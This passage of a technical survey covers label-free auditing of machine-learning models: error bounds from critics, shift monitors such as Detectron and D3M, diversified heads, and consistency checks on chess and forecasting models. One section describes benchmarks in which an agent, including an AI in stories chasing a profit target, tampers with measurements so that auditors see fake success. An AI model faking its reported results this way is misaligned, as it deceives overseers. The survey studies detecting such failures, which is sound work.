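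The critic's training curve provides a weaker check that needs no labels. The critic's agreement with the audited model on source data rises quickly and steadily when the critic has enough information, but slowly and with setbacks when it has too little. Rosenfeld and Garg measure this with a "validity score", which is the highest agreement reached divided by the sum of the starting agreement and the sizes of all the rises and falls on the way there. If agreement goes from 60% to 90% to 100%, the score is 1/(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 1. If it goes from 60% to 80%, back to 50% and up to 90%, the score is 0.9/(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.6. Low scores tended to accompany bounds that were too low, but the relation was rough, and this was the first formula they tried.

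A tester can expect this method to be less reliable for models produced by domain-adversarial training, which tries to make a network's features look the same on source and target data in the hope that the classifier will then work on both. A good critic can be used to tell the two datasets apart. At the coral site, guessing "new site" whenever the shape detector and the rock detector disagree, and "old site" otherwise, is right for all the source images and half the target images, or 75% overall. Features that make such guessing impossible also rule out a good critic, whether or not the audited model has become more accurate. For models trained this way, coverage with logits fell to 75%.

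### Making the bound less conservative where the data overlap

Some target inputs closely resemble source inputs, and on these the critic's two training objectives conflict. Training rewards the critic for agreeing with the audited model on the source input and for disagreeing with it on the similar target input. Mishra and Liu (2025) found in *ODD* that this conflict makes critics disagree with the audited model more than necessary, even on source data, so the resulting bounds are too pessimistic.

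The remedy, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, first trains a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. It then weights each input in the disagreement part of the critic's training by the classifier's estimated probability that the input comes from the target data. Suppose the two coral datasets are equally large. Coral on rock makes up half the source images and a quarter of the target images, so an ideal domain classifier gives it a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. Bare sand gets the same weight. Coral on sand and bare rock never occur in the source data, so they get a weight of 1, and the critic's training concentrates on the 500 images where the rock detector might be wrong.

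The method assumes that the audited model's error on familiar-looking inputs is no higher in the target data than in the source data. It lowered the average estimation error from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. These figures are for critics on logits and exclude domain-adversarial models. Mishra and Liu suspect the additional coverage failures occur when the domain classifier overestimates the overlap.

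A wrong feature could cause this, because Mishra and Liu train the domain classifier on the same features or logits as the critic. If these don't capture shape, coral on sand looks to the classifier like bare sand from the old site and loses most of its weight. The method also doesn't help against the water-colour critic, since every image with greener water is recognisably new and keeps its full weight.

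### An alarm instead of a bound

A hospital may care less about a model's exact error than about when to stop using it. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test for this purpose designed to work with as few as ten target inputs. Detectron trains critics to fit the source data while disagreeing with the audited model on the target sample. Fitting the source data takes priority, because disagreeing on the whole target sample counts about as much in training as avoiding one source mistake.

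With so few inputs, a flexible critic can disagree on some just by memorising them. Detectron therefore runs the same procedure many times on equally small samples of held-out source data, which shows how much disagreement to expect without a shift. It raises an alarm if the disagreement on the target sample exceeds, say, 95% of these reference values, so about 5% of samples without a shift set off a false alarm. If training goes on too long, critics can memorise both the source and target samples, and the difference in disagreement disappears.

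The reference runs don't rule out a critic that uses water colour to disagree. The water in held-out source images looks the same as in training, so water colour can't help a critic disagree there, but it can at the new site. A sufficiently flexible critic will therefore trigger the alarm even if the audited model is as accurate as before. An alarm shows that a critic can fit the source data and still disagree with the audited model at the new site. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

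### The D3M monitor

Detectron has to train new critics for each check and needs access to the source data, which may contain patient records that a hospital cannot keep on the monitoring device. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements with D3M, a three-stage monitor that draws random alternatives to the model's answers instead of training critics.

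1. **Train.** The engineers give the network a last layer that produces a probability distribution over the logits of each input instead of fixed logits. The model's official answer is the class with the highest probability after averaging over this distribution.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws a small sample of held-out source inputs. For each input it draws 5,000 sets of logits, and from each set it draws a class at random according to the resulting probabilities. This gives 5,000 alternative lists of answers for the sample. D3M records the highest share of answers on which any of these lists differs from the official one. It repeats this for 1,000 samples to obtain the reference values.
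3. **Deploy.** At regular intervals, D3M calculates the same maximum for a sample of target inputs of the same size. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the top 10% of the reference values, or whatever share the user has chosen.

The next table gives detection rates on three datasets where accuracy is known to fall. The heart disease model was trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. The other two datasets, CIFAR-10.1 (photographs) and Camelyon17 (tissue images), are the ones from the previous section.

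| Detection rate | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
| Heart disease, D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1, Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1, D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |
| Camelyon17, D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

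D3M's rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected these same shifts, which a user without labelled examples of a shift can't do. They also averaged only over training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on source data, repeating the training until they had ten such runs. A user can filter runs the same way, since this needs no target data. The Detectron figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported for a false alarm rate of 5%, so the comparison somewhat favours D3M. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease with 50 inputs.

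The team then used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days of admission. A model trained on older records lost little accuracy in later half-years, and D3M, set to a false alarm rate of 5%, raised few alarms. The team trained another model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then tested it on growing shares of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its performance clearly dropped, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

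Nguyen and colleagues studied an idealised version of D3M that searches through all rivals with a low source error. They proved that it rarely raises an alarm over a harmless shift, meaning one after which no such rival disagrees with the model more often than before. They also found a case where more data cannot help it detect a harmful shift. Suppose one rival's disagreement with the model rises from 1% on source data to 8% on target data, while another's falls from 10% to 5%. The highest disagreement drops from 10% to 8%, so there is no alarm, even though the first rival now disagrees eight times as often. This is less likely when the audited model is more accurate, because rivals that also fit the source data then cannot disagree with it as often there.

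The practical version of D3M has a more serious weakness for detecting wrong features. It draws the alternative answers separately for each input, so they don't follow a consistent rule such as "coral shape means coral". How much they differ from the official answers depends only on how uncertain the model is about each input, which makes this version more like the confidence-based estimators than a search for a rival. If the rock detector responds only to rock, it is as uncertain about coral on sand as about bare sand. The new site has the same mix of rock and sand as the source data, so D3M would raise an alarm no more often than it does without a shift.

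### Training losses that miss the largest disagreement

If the search misses the strongest rival, it gives a smaller error bound, which looks more precise but may be false. The usual training methods can cause this even with unlimited data. Disagreement is yes-or-no, but networks learn by small adjustments to a smooth score, so developers replace disagreement with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the losses used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Ginsberg and colleagues can reach their best value without producing the largest discrepancy. This flaw is called Bayes inconsistency.

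Minimizing Detectron's loss can produce a critic that agrees with the audited model on images where the strongest critic would disagree. In an example with ten classes, one kind of image makes up 1% of the source data and 2% of the target data. Disagreeing on all these images adds two percentage points of target disagreement and only one of source disagreement, so the strongest critic disagrees on them. Detectron's loss rewards a critic for raising the probability of every class other than the audited model's answer. With equal weight on both datasets, the loss is lowest when the critic gives that answer a probability of 33.3% and each of the nine others 7.4%. The audited model's answer is then still the critic's most probable class, so the critic agrees.

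With ten classes, this happens whenever such images are between 0.11 and 1 times as common in the source data as in the target data. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is 0.56 to 1. With only two classes, as in the coral example, the problem doesn't arise, because a critic that puts most of its probability on "not this class" is putting it on the one other class.

Let *p* be the probability that the critic gives to the audited model's answer. Marchant and colleagues propose the loss

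$$-\ln(1-p)$$

for target inputs, and keep the standard −ln *p* for source inputs. The new loss lowers *p* without dictating how to divide the remaining probability. Marchant and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, minimising it always finds the largest discrepancy. That seems too strong for more than two classes. In the example, the best value of *p* is again 1/3, and the loss is the same whether the other 2/3 goes to one class or is spread evenly over nine. The critic disagrees in the first case and agrees in the second. The new loss removes the pressure towards an even spread, but it doesn't exclude one.

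Marchant and colleagues' loss did work better in practice. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. When they altered half of the target images to make the bound fail, it found the largest discrepancy of the three losses every time. When they used it in Detectron to detect the heart disease shift, this time with five degrees of severity as classes, the AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. Even so, with either their loss or Rosenfeld and Garg's, the error bound failed more often than its guarantee allows when *δ* was small, so a stated 1% chance of failure should not be taken literally.

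### Choosing the critic, the sample size and the threshold

The choice of critic matters most. A critic on logits gives the tightest bound but may have no access to a feature that the audited model ignores. A team that suspects a wrong feature should at least use the full features, and could also train a critic on the raw images or on the features of a network trained on other data. Rosenfeld and Garg's coverage figures don't apply to those versions. It helps to report several bounds side by side, because if the bound is 5% with logits and 60% with features, the conclusion depends on which rivals the team considers plausible.

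The team can also look at the images where the critic disagrees with the model. Even people who don't know the right answers may notice that the disputed images all show coral shapes on sand, or that the critic has reversed the model's answer on every image with green water. They can then discard an absurd critic, train another without access to colour, and recalculate the bound.

The bound's correction for sampling error shrinks as the number of held-out inputs grows. With *δ* = 1%, the correction is 34 points for 100 source and 100 target inputs, and 3.4 points for 10,000 of each. Keeping it below 5 points takes about 4,600 of each. When the two numbers are equal, extra source inputs help more than extra target inputs, and source inputs already have labels. Raising *δ* from 1% to 5% helps little, lowering the correction from 10.7 to 8.7 points with 1,000 of each.

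An alarm's threshold has to account for repeated use. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate that checks a fresh sample every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift, if the weekly results are independent. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the weekly rate must be about 0.1%. D3M's 1,000 reference values are too few to set such a threshold reliably, since only one of them would lie above it. Nguyen and colleagues mention a sequential test, which is designed for continuous monitoring, but it needs the true labels, even if they arrive late. Without labels, a team can use a strict threshold and larger samples, or check a second, fresh sample after a first alarm before taking the model out of service. At the 5% level, two alarms in a row would occur by chance in about one of 400 such pairs, but a harmless change such as greener water would set off both.

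## Training several models on different features and comparing them

Diversification methods train several models that all fit the source data, with a penalty meant to make each one rely on a different feature. If the penalty works, a team can compare the audited model's answers with those of the new models to see which of these features it uses. Bounds and alarms can show that a model may have become unreliable, but not which feature is responsible. A critic gives only a hint, since it may disagree with the audited model because of something irrelevant, such as greener water.

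### The shared procedure

The models are often "heads" of a single network. A head is a last layer that turns the features computed by the rest of the network into an answer. Researchers developed these methods to train better models, but a team can also use them for an audit, in four steps:

1. Train two or more heads to give the right labels on the source data.
2. In the same training, penalise the heads for giving similar answers on unlabelled target data.
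3. Sort the target images by how strongly the heads disagree, and look at the most disputed ones.
4. Compare the audited model's answers on the disputed images with those of each head.

At the coral site, a successful run produces a rock head and a shape head. The heads agree on images of coral on rock and images of bare sand, and disagree on the other 500 images. The audited rock detector gives the same answer as the rock head on all 500, so the team learns without any target labels which feature the detector uses, but still doesn't know which head is right.

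The mix rate is the share of target inputs on which the candidate features point to different answers, and here it is 50%. The methods differ mainly in how they penalise agreement, and each penalty suits a different mix rate.

### Three ways to penalise agreement

*Diversify and Disambiguate* introduced DivDis, which trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on the target data, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. The penalty is the mutual information of the answers,

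$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of target images on which one head answers *a* and the other *b*. For the rock and shape heads it is zero, because each of the four pairs of answers occurs on 25% of the images, which is 50% × 50%. A head that always contradicted the rock head would get the highest possible penalty, the same as an exact copy, since it relies on the same feature.

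If two features are independent, the mix rate depends only on how often each one appears. It is 50% if each feature is present in half the images, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% if 10% of the images show coral shapes and 20% show rock.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, which trains separate models one after the other. The first model gets ordinary training, and the second must fit the source labels while contradicting the first on every target image. If the two models give "coral" the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the penalty is the average over target images of

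$$-\ln\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big].$$

In a simple case with two features that always match in the source data, D-BAT's second model provably relies on the feature that the first one ignores. The proof requires target data that contain the features in new combinations. At the coral site, however, the shape detector contradicts the rock detector on only half the images, so D-BAT's penalty is lower for a model that reverses the rock detector's answers in greener water than for the shape detector.

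*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that requires the heads to disagree on only some of the target images. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and ACE selects that share of the images, choosing those on which the heads already disagree most. It then trains the heads to disagree confidently on the selected images.

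The next table gives the penalty for the correct pair (one rock head and one shape head) at three possible mix rates. It assumes that each feature is present in half the images, that the two kinds of disputed image are equally common, and that each head is always 99% confident. Values can be compared only within a row.

| Penalty for the correct pair | Mix rate 10% | Mix rate 50% | Mix rate 100% |
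|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.33 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Daniels and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally for two heads. Under DivDis and D-BAT, the correct pair gets the lowest possible penalty at only one mix rate. Under ACE, it does so at any mix rate above the bound, provided that the bound also holds for each direction of disagreement. But other pairs can also get a low penalty. If the true mix rate is 50% and the bound is 10%, many pairs that disagree on only 100 of the 1,000 images do, so a loose bound does little to help training find the correct pair.

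### One ACE update at the coral site

Suppose ACE receives four target images, one of each kind, with a bound of 50%. It must therefore select two images, one for each direction of disagreement. Both heads still rely mostly on rock, but head B also responds a little to shape.

| Image | Head A: probability of coral | Head B: probability of coral | A "coral", B "no coral" | A "no coral", B "coral" |
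|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral on rock | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Coral on sand | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Bare rock | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Bare sand | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two columns are products of the heads' probabilities. For bare rock, the chance that A answers "coral" and B answers "no coral" is 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. This is the highest value in its column, so ACE selects bare rock and assigns it that pair of answers. It selects coral on sand for the opposite pair.

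The loss on each selected image is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 = 1.14. The update adjusts the network to reduce both this loss and the errors on labelled source images. The loss has a stronger effect on head B, which gave its assigned answers a probability of only 0.4. As that probability rises above 0.5 on both images, head B starts to act as a shape detector, while head A becomes a purer rock detector. The other two images don't affect the penalty, and the source labels keep the heads in agreement on images like them.

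ACE repeats this for every batch and raises the bound gradually from zero, so it selects only the clearest cases at first. The method depends on some initial difference between the heads. If neither head responded to shape at all, each would give the same output for coral on sand as for bare sand, and ACE would have no basis for selecting one image over the other.

### The 2025 comparison

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with a complete correlation. Three were artificial, including one of pictures that place a handwritten digit next to a car or truck. The others were based on Waterbirds, on portraits in which hair colour coincides with gender, and on sentence pairs in which negation words coincide with contradiction. They tested each dataset at mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and measured how accurately the two heads matched the two features.

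ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10% and got worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 50%, and D-BAT at 100%. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate, probably because in some datasets neither feature was clearly easier to learn, so its first model learned a mixture of both.

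They also tested the original Waterbirds data, where the correlation is incomplete. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Accuracy of a head on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
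| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |

The difference in worst-group accuracy between ACE and DivDis is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 8.1 points for DivDis. The last column matters more for an audit, because a head that classifies backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy is a much clearer reference for reliance on the background than one with 72.9% accuracy.

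In both experiments, Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to decide which head to score on which feature. The figures therefore measure how good the heads were once they had been correctly matched to features. A team without labels would need another way to match them.

Results also vary a lot between laboratories. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% for DivDis on Waterbirds, over 13 points higher than Daniels and colleagues found, but it used training settings tuned on labelled target data. Daniels and colleagues tuned theirs without target labels, which is closer to the situation in an audit.

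### Estimating the mix rate

A wrong assumption about the mix rate can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) independently tested DivDis and D-BAT on the pictures of digits and vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix rate differed from the one at which each method works best, and neither changing the penalty strength nor adding more heads made up for the loss.

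Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate by running ACE with a range of bounds. The penalty on held-out data should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then rise. For the heads that are 99% confident at the coral site, the penalty is 0.04 at a bound of 50% and about 1.6 at 60%, because at 60% ACE has to include 100 images on which the heads agree. On real training runs, this method gave a very strong signal for artificial images and a moderate one for more realistic photographs. However, the team knew the true mix rates when it chose the cut-off for a rise, so the cut-off may not work as well on new data.

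The estimate also depends on which features the heads can use. If the heads can detect greener water, they can disagree on every image from the new site while still fitting the source data. The penalty then stays low up to a bound of 100%, so the team would conclude that the mix rate is 100%. Looking at the disputed images would help catch this error too, since they would include ordinary coral on rock, where rock and shape give the same answer.

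### A trial on tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a task where the wrong feature is a misleading measurement. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred, but an agent can sometimes manipulate all of them. In one dataset, each example is a short computer program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's contents for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three, for example by leaving an equally hard rock and altering the other two checks.

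The other dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system that has to reach a profit target. GPT-4 also predicts what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. Its answer to whether the money is really there counts as the truth.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may not be. In the trusted part, all measurements are therefore positive exactly when the diamond is there. A detector has to separate real positives from fake ones in the untrusted part, and is scored by AUROC.

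ACE came within one point of the best method on the diamond programs. On the stories it fell short of the best method but clearly beat the simple baselines, such as a classifier trained only on trusted examples. The best method looks for untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another, as they may after a failed attempt at tampering. ACE treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled and ignored their measurements, so it could be useful against an agent that never produces such contradictions. It had the advantage of a 10% bound that was close to the actual share of fake positives.

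### Choosing a head without target labels

In this trial, the researchers knew in advance which head to trust. Researchers usually don't know this, and no rule based only on the data can always choose correctly. For example, the two coral worlds described earlier have the same images and trained heads, but the shape head is right in one world and the rock head is right in the other.

The published methods often use a few target labels for this step. By default, DivDis uses labels for the 16 target images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets more of them right. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, one label was enough. At the coral site, a single specimen from a disputed image could be enough to choose between the models, if anyone could obtain one.

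Researchers have proposed many rules for choosing between models without labels, but these have performed poorly. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) note in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* that several such rules correlate weakly or negatively with target accuracy. In one of their tests, models trained on photographs were applied to clip art, and the model selected by reweighted source accuracy was 49.3 points less accurate than the best available. The model with the most confident outputs was only 0.3 points less accurate than the best in that test, but 9.1 points less accurate when the models were trained on sketches and applied to photographs.

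Kay and colleagues' own method first rates each model by its agreement with the consensus of all the models. Without any labels, this rating matched or beat the best existing rules on 20 of 26 tasks. But if the candidates were three rock heads and one shape head, the consensus would favour rock, and with only two equally confident heads there would be no consensus on the disputed images. The full method then uses labels from an expert. With fewer than 25 labels, it found a model within one point of the best over half the time. On one language task, however, the model it selected after 100 labels was 56 points worse than the best.

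#### Looking at the disputed images

As with a critic, people may be able to tell from the disputed images which features separate the heads, even if they can't say which answer is right. If one head relies on shape and the other on rock, a biologist who can rule out dead skeletons and invisible crusts can choose the shape head.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* also shows how to choose a head using source data. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most influence a head's output. On a training picture with a digit and a vehicle, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. Someone who knows the task is about vehicles can choose the right head from that single picture.

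This works less well if the features occupy the same part of the image, like a coral's shape and colour. It may not work at all for a judgement about advanced research, where the reason the models disagree may be as hard to understand as the answer.

#### Using a known asymmetry

In the tampering trial, the agent had no reason to manipulate the measurements when the outcome was actually good, so the two features could disagree only when the measurements were positive and the outcome was bad. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained ACE's heads to disagree only in that direction. The head that answers "no" on the disputed examples is then the right one, and it can be identified without labels.

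How reliable such a rule is depends on the reason behind it. Roger and colleagues write that a true outcome "almost always" comes with positive measurements, and some of their stories include an outsider who tries to make a success look like a failure. There is no such rule for the coral site, because a wrong feature there can cause both missed corals and false alarms.

#### Leaving disputed cases undecided

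A team that can't choose between two heads can keep both and accept only the answers on which they agree. At the coral site, this gives 500 answers, 250 "coral" and 250 "no coral", that are right whichever head is correct. The team leaves the other 500 images, half the survey, undecided rather than guessing, so the number of coral images is between 250 and 750.

Pagliardini and colleagues do something similar by averaging the models' probabilities, which gives values near 0.5 where confident models disagree. They trained classifiers on five kinds of object and tested them on unfamiliar kinds. Ordinary ensembles often gave probabilities above 0.9, but D-BAT ensembles mostly gave probabilities below 0.7. The D-BAT ensembles were almost as accurate on familiar objects, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

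This approach is useless if the models disagree too much. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. It uses the diversity of five models' predictions as a warning sign, with a score based on the highest probability that any model gives to each class. The score rises when confident models choose different classes. In the version that was best at recognising slightly corrupted photographs, the five models gave five different answers on almost every image, clean or corrupted. The score was still slightly higher for corrupted photographs, but accuracy on clean ones was 1%. A team should therefore check how often its models disagree on held-out source data before treating disagreement as a warning.

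The two heads can also agree on a wrong answer if they both rely on wrong features that happen to coincide on some target images.

### Irrelevant features and features that no head learned

Heads can satisfy the penalty by using a feature unrelated to the task. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails if telling source images from target images is easier than learning another useful feature. Daniels and colleagues report a similar weakness in ACE, where heads may differ by using unrelated features as long as the heads fit the source labels.

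Adding more heads doesn't remove the problem. With two target images and two possible answers for each, there are four ways to label the pair. The three wrong ways differ from one another on at least one image, yet none gets more than one image right. Benoit and colleagues proved more generally that, for *n* target images, there can be 2*n* − 1 heads that all differ from one another on at least half the images, while none is right on more than half. For the 1,000 images from the coral site, that is 1,999 heads. Diversity helps only if the training also favours features that matter for the task.

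That preference comes largely from the network's design and its earlier training. Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis and D-BAT with several pretrained networks on photographs of household and office objects and on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background are completely correlated in the training data. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy predicted performance poorly, since the network that scored highest on ImageNet did much worse than others on these tasks. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with two, three, four or five models.

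Changing the unlabelled target data can reverse which network performs better. In one experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images. With one set of images, a simple network reached 89.2% and a larger one 56.7%. With another set, the simple network reached 55.4% and the larger one 77.0%. They scored the best available head each time, so better selection could not have closed the gaps. Likewise, a team cannot select a head that relies on the coral's shape if no head has learned it.

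Rubinstein and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT had little effect at the scale of ImageNet. On slightly corrupted photographs, five models trained with either method gave on average only 1.04 different answers per image, compared with 1.11 for models that differed only in ordinary training settings. They also tested the models on drawings and other artistic versions of familiar objects, which both methods had used as their unlabelled data. The best of the five models, chosen with test labels, was 44.3% accurate for D-BAT and 40.8% for DivDis, compared with 44.7% for a single ordinary model.

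This tests reliance on wrong features less directly, because ImageNet has no single feature that fully predicts the labels. Rubinstein and colleagues also trained only the last two layers of each network, which limits the features the models could learn, and they were comparing the older methods with their own. Still, it shows that heads can agree because the method failed to make them differ. Agreement between two heads on nearly all target images is therefore weak evidence that only one feature fits the source data.

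A team can test for this failure by repeating the training with several networks and penalties, as long as it has suitable unlabelled data. The choice of data affects some tasks more than others. When Pagliardini and colleagues used D-BAT to train models to disagree on pictures of other objects instead of the target images, accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, but accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changed. If the available images lack the necessary combinations of features, the team can try generated images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) describes ensembles of 100 networks trained to disagree on pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. For the coral survey, the generator would have to produce coral on sand after training on pictures that show coral only on rock, and the team should check its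 pictures to confirm this.

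## Checking whether a model's answers are consistent with one another

A consistency check needs only the model being audited. It extends the symmetry test described earlier to any known relation between correct answers, even if nobody knows the answers. For instance, if a model answers "coral" for a seabed photograph and "no coral" for its mirror image, one of the answers is wrong.

Violations give a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose a model changes its answer on 60 of 1,000 photographs when the tester mirrors them. Each of these pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 60 of the 2,000 answers, or 3%, are wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes the check. The 60 wrong answers could also all be on the mirrored photographs, which may never appear in deployment.

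### From software testing to superhuman models

Software engineers have long had to test programs whose output nobody can easily verify. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a solution in 1998, in a report now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester derives new inputs from old ones and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. For any *x*, sin(*x* + π) = −sin(*x*), so if the program returns 0.84 for *x* = 1 and −0.80 for *x* = 1 + π, the tester can tell that it has a fault without knowing the sine of 1.

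Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to models whose decisions people cannot judge. Each of their rules combines a condition *P* on the inputs with a condition *Q* on the unknown right answers *y*:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;Q(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

If the inputs satisfy *P* but the model's outputs violate *Q*, at least one output is wrong. The procedure has five steps:

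1. List relations that right answers must obey. People must be able to verify these relations even though they can't verify the answers.
2. Generate linked inputs, and put each one to the model separately. A language model that sees the linked questions together can make its answers match.
3. Set a tolerance for small differences, and repeat some identical questions to measure random variation.
4. Count the violations, and report refusals and missing answers alongside them.
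5. Search for the worst violations, for example by repeatedly altering the inputs that produced the largest ones so far.

### Chess positions

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). People can't say what the right score is, but even a beginner can understand these four relations:

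- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the score.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change the score.
- Making the move that the program itself recommends should hardly change the score.
- Exchanging the two players' positions doesn't change the score of the player to move.

| Relation | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
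|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large violations were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move Leela itself had recommended.

The team found more of the severe cases by using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising positions. The share of rotated or reflected positions with a difference above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2% in three runs of the search, although small differences became less common.

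Language models do much worse on such tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score 500 chess positions without pawns before and after a 180-degree rotation of the board. Each model's two scores were within three pawns' worth of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. Only one of the six reasoned step by step before answering, so newer models in their usual settings may do better.

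The same study shows why missing answers matter. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average difference, but it gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 of the 500 pairs. Another model did so in only 32 pairs, and its average left out most of its failures.

### Forecasts and legal judgements

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts and checked them for four kinds of consistency. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, and rewording a question must not change the answer. If a quantity can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest, its forecasts must not move in the other. The probabilities of two events *A* and *B* must satisfy Bayes' rule, P(*A*|*B*)P(*B*) = P(*B*|*A*)P(*A*). The team measured violations on a scale from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. For negation, a violation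 is strong if the two probabilities sum to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-directional quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When the team repeated identical questions, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse criminal record. A second, older model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its answer, but rewording the fact to which it gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" answers. All these models are now old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest.

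### Measuring contradictions as a betting profit

A 10-point mismatch may be more serious in one relation than in another, so comparing violations requires a common scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses arbitrage, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities.

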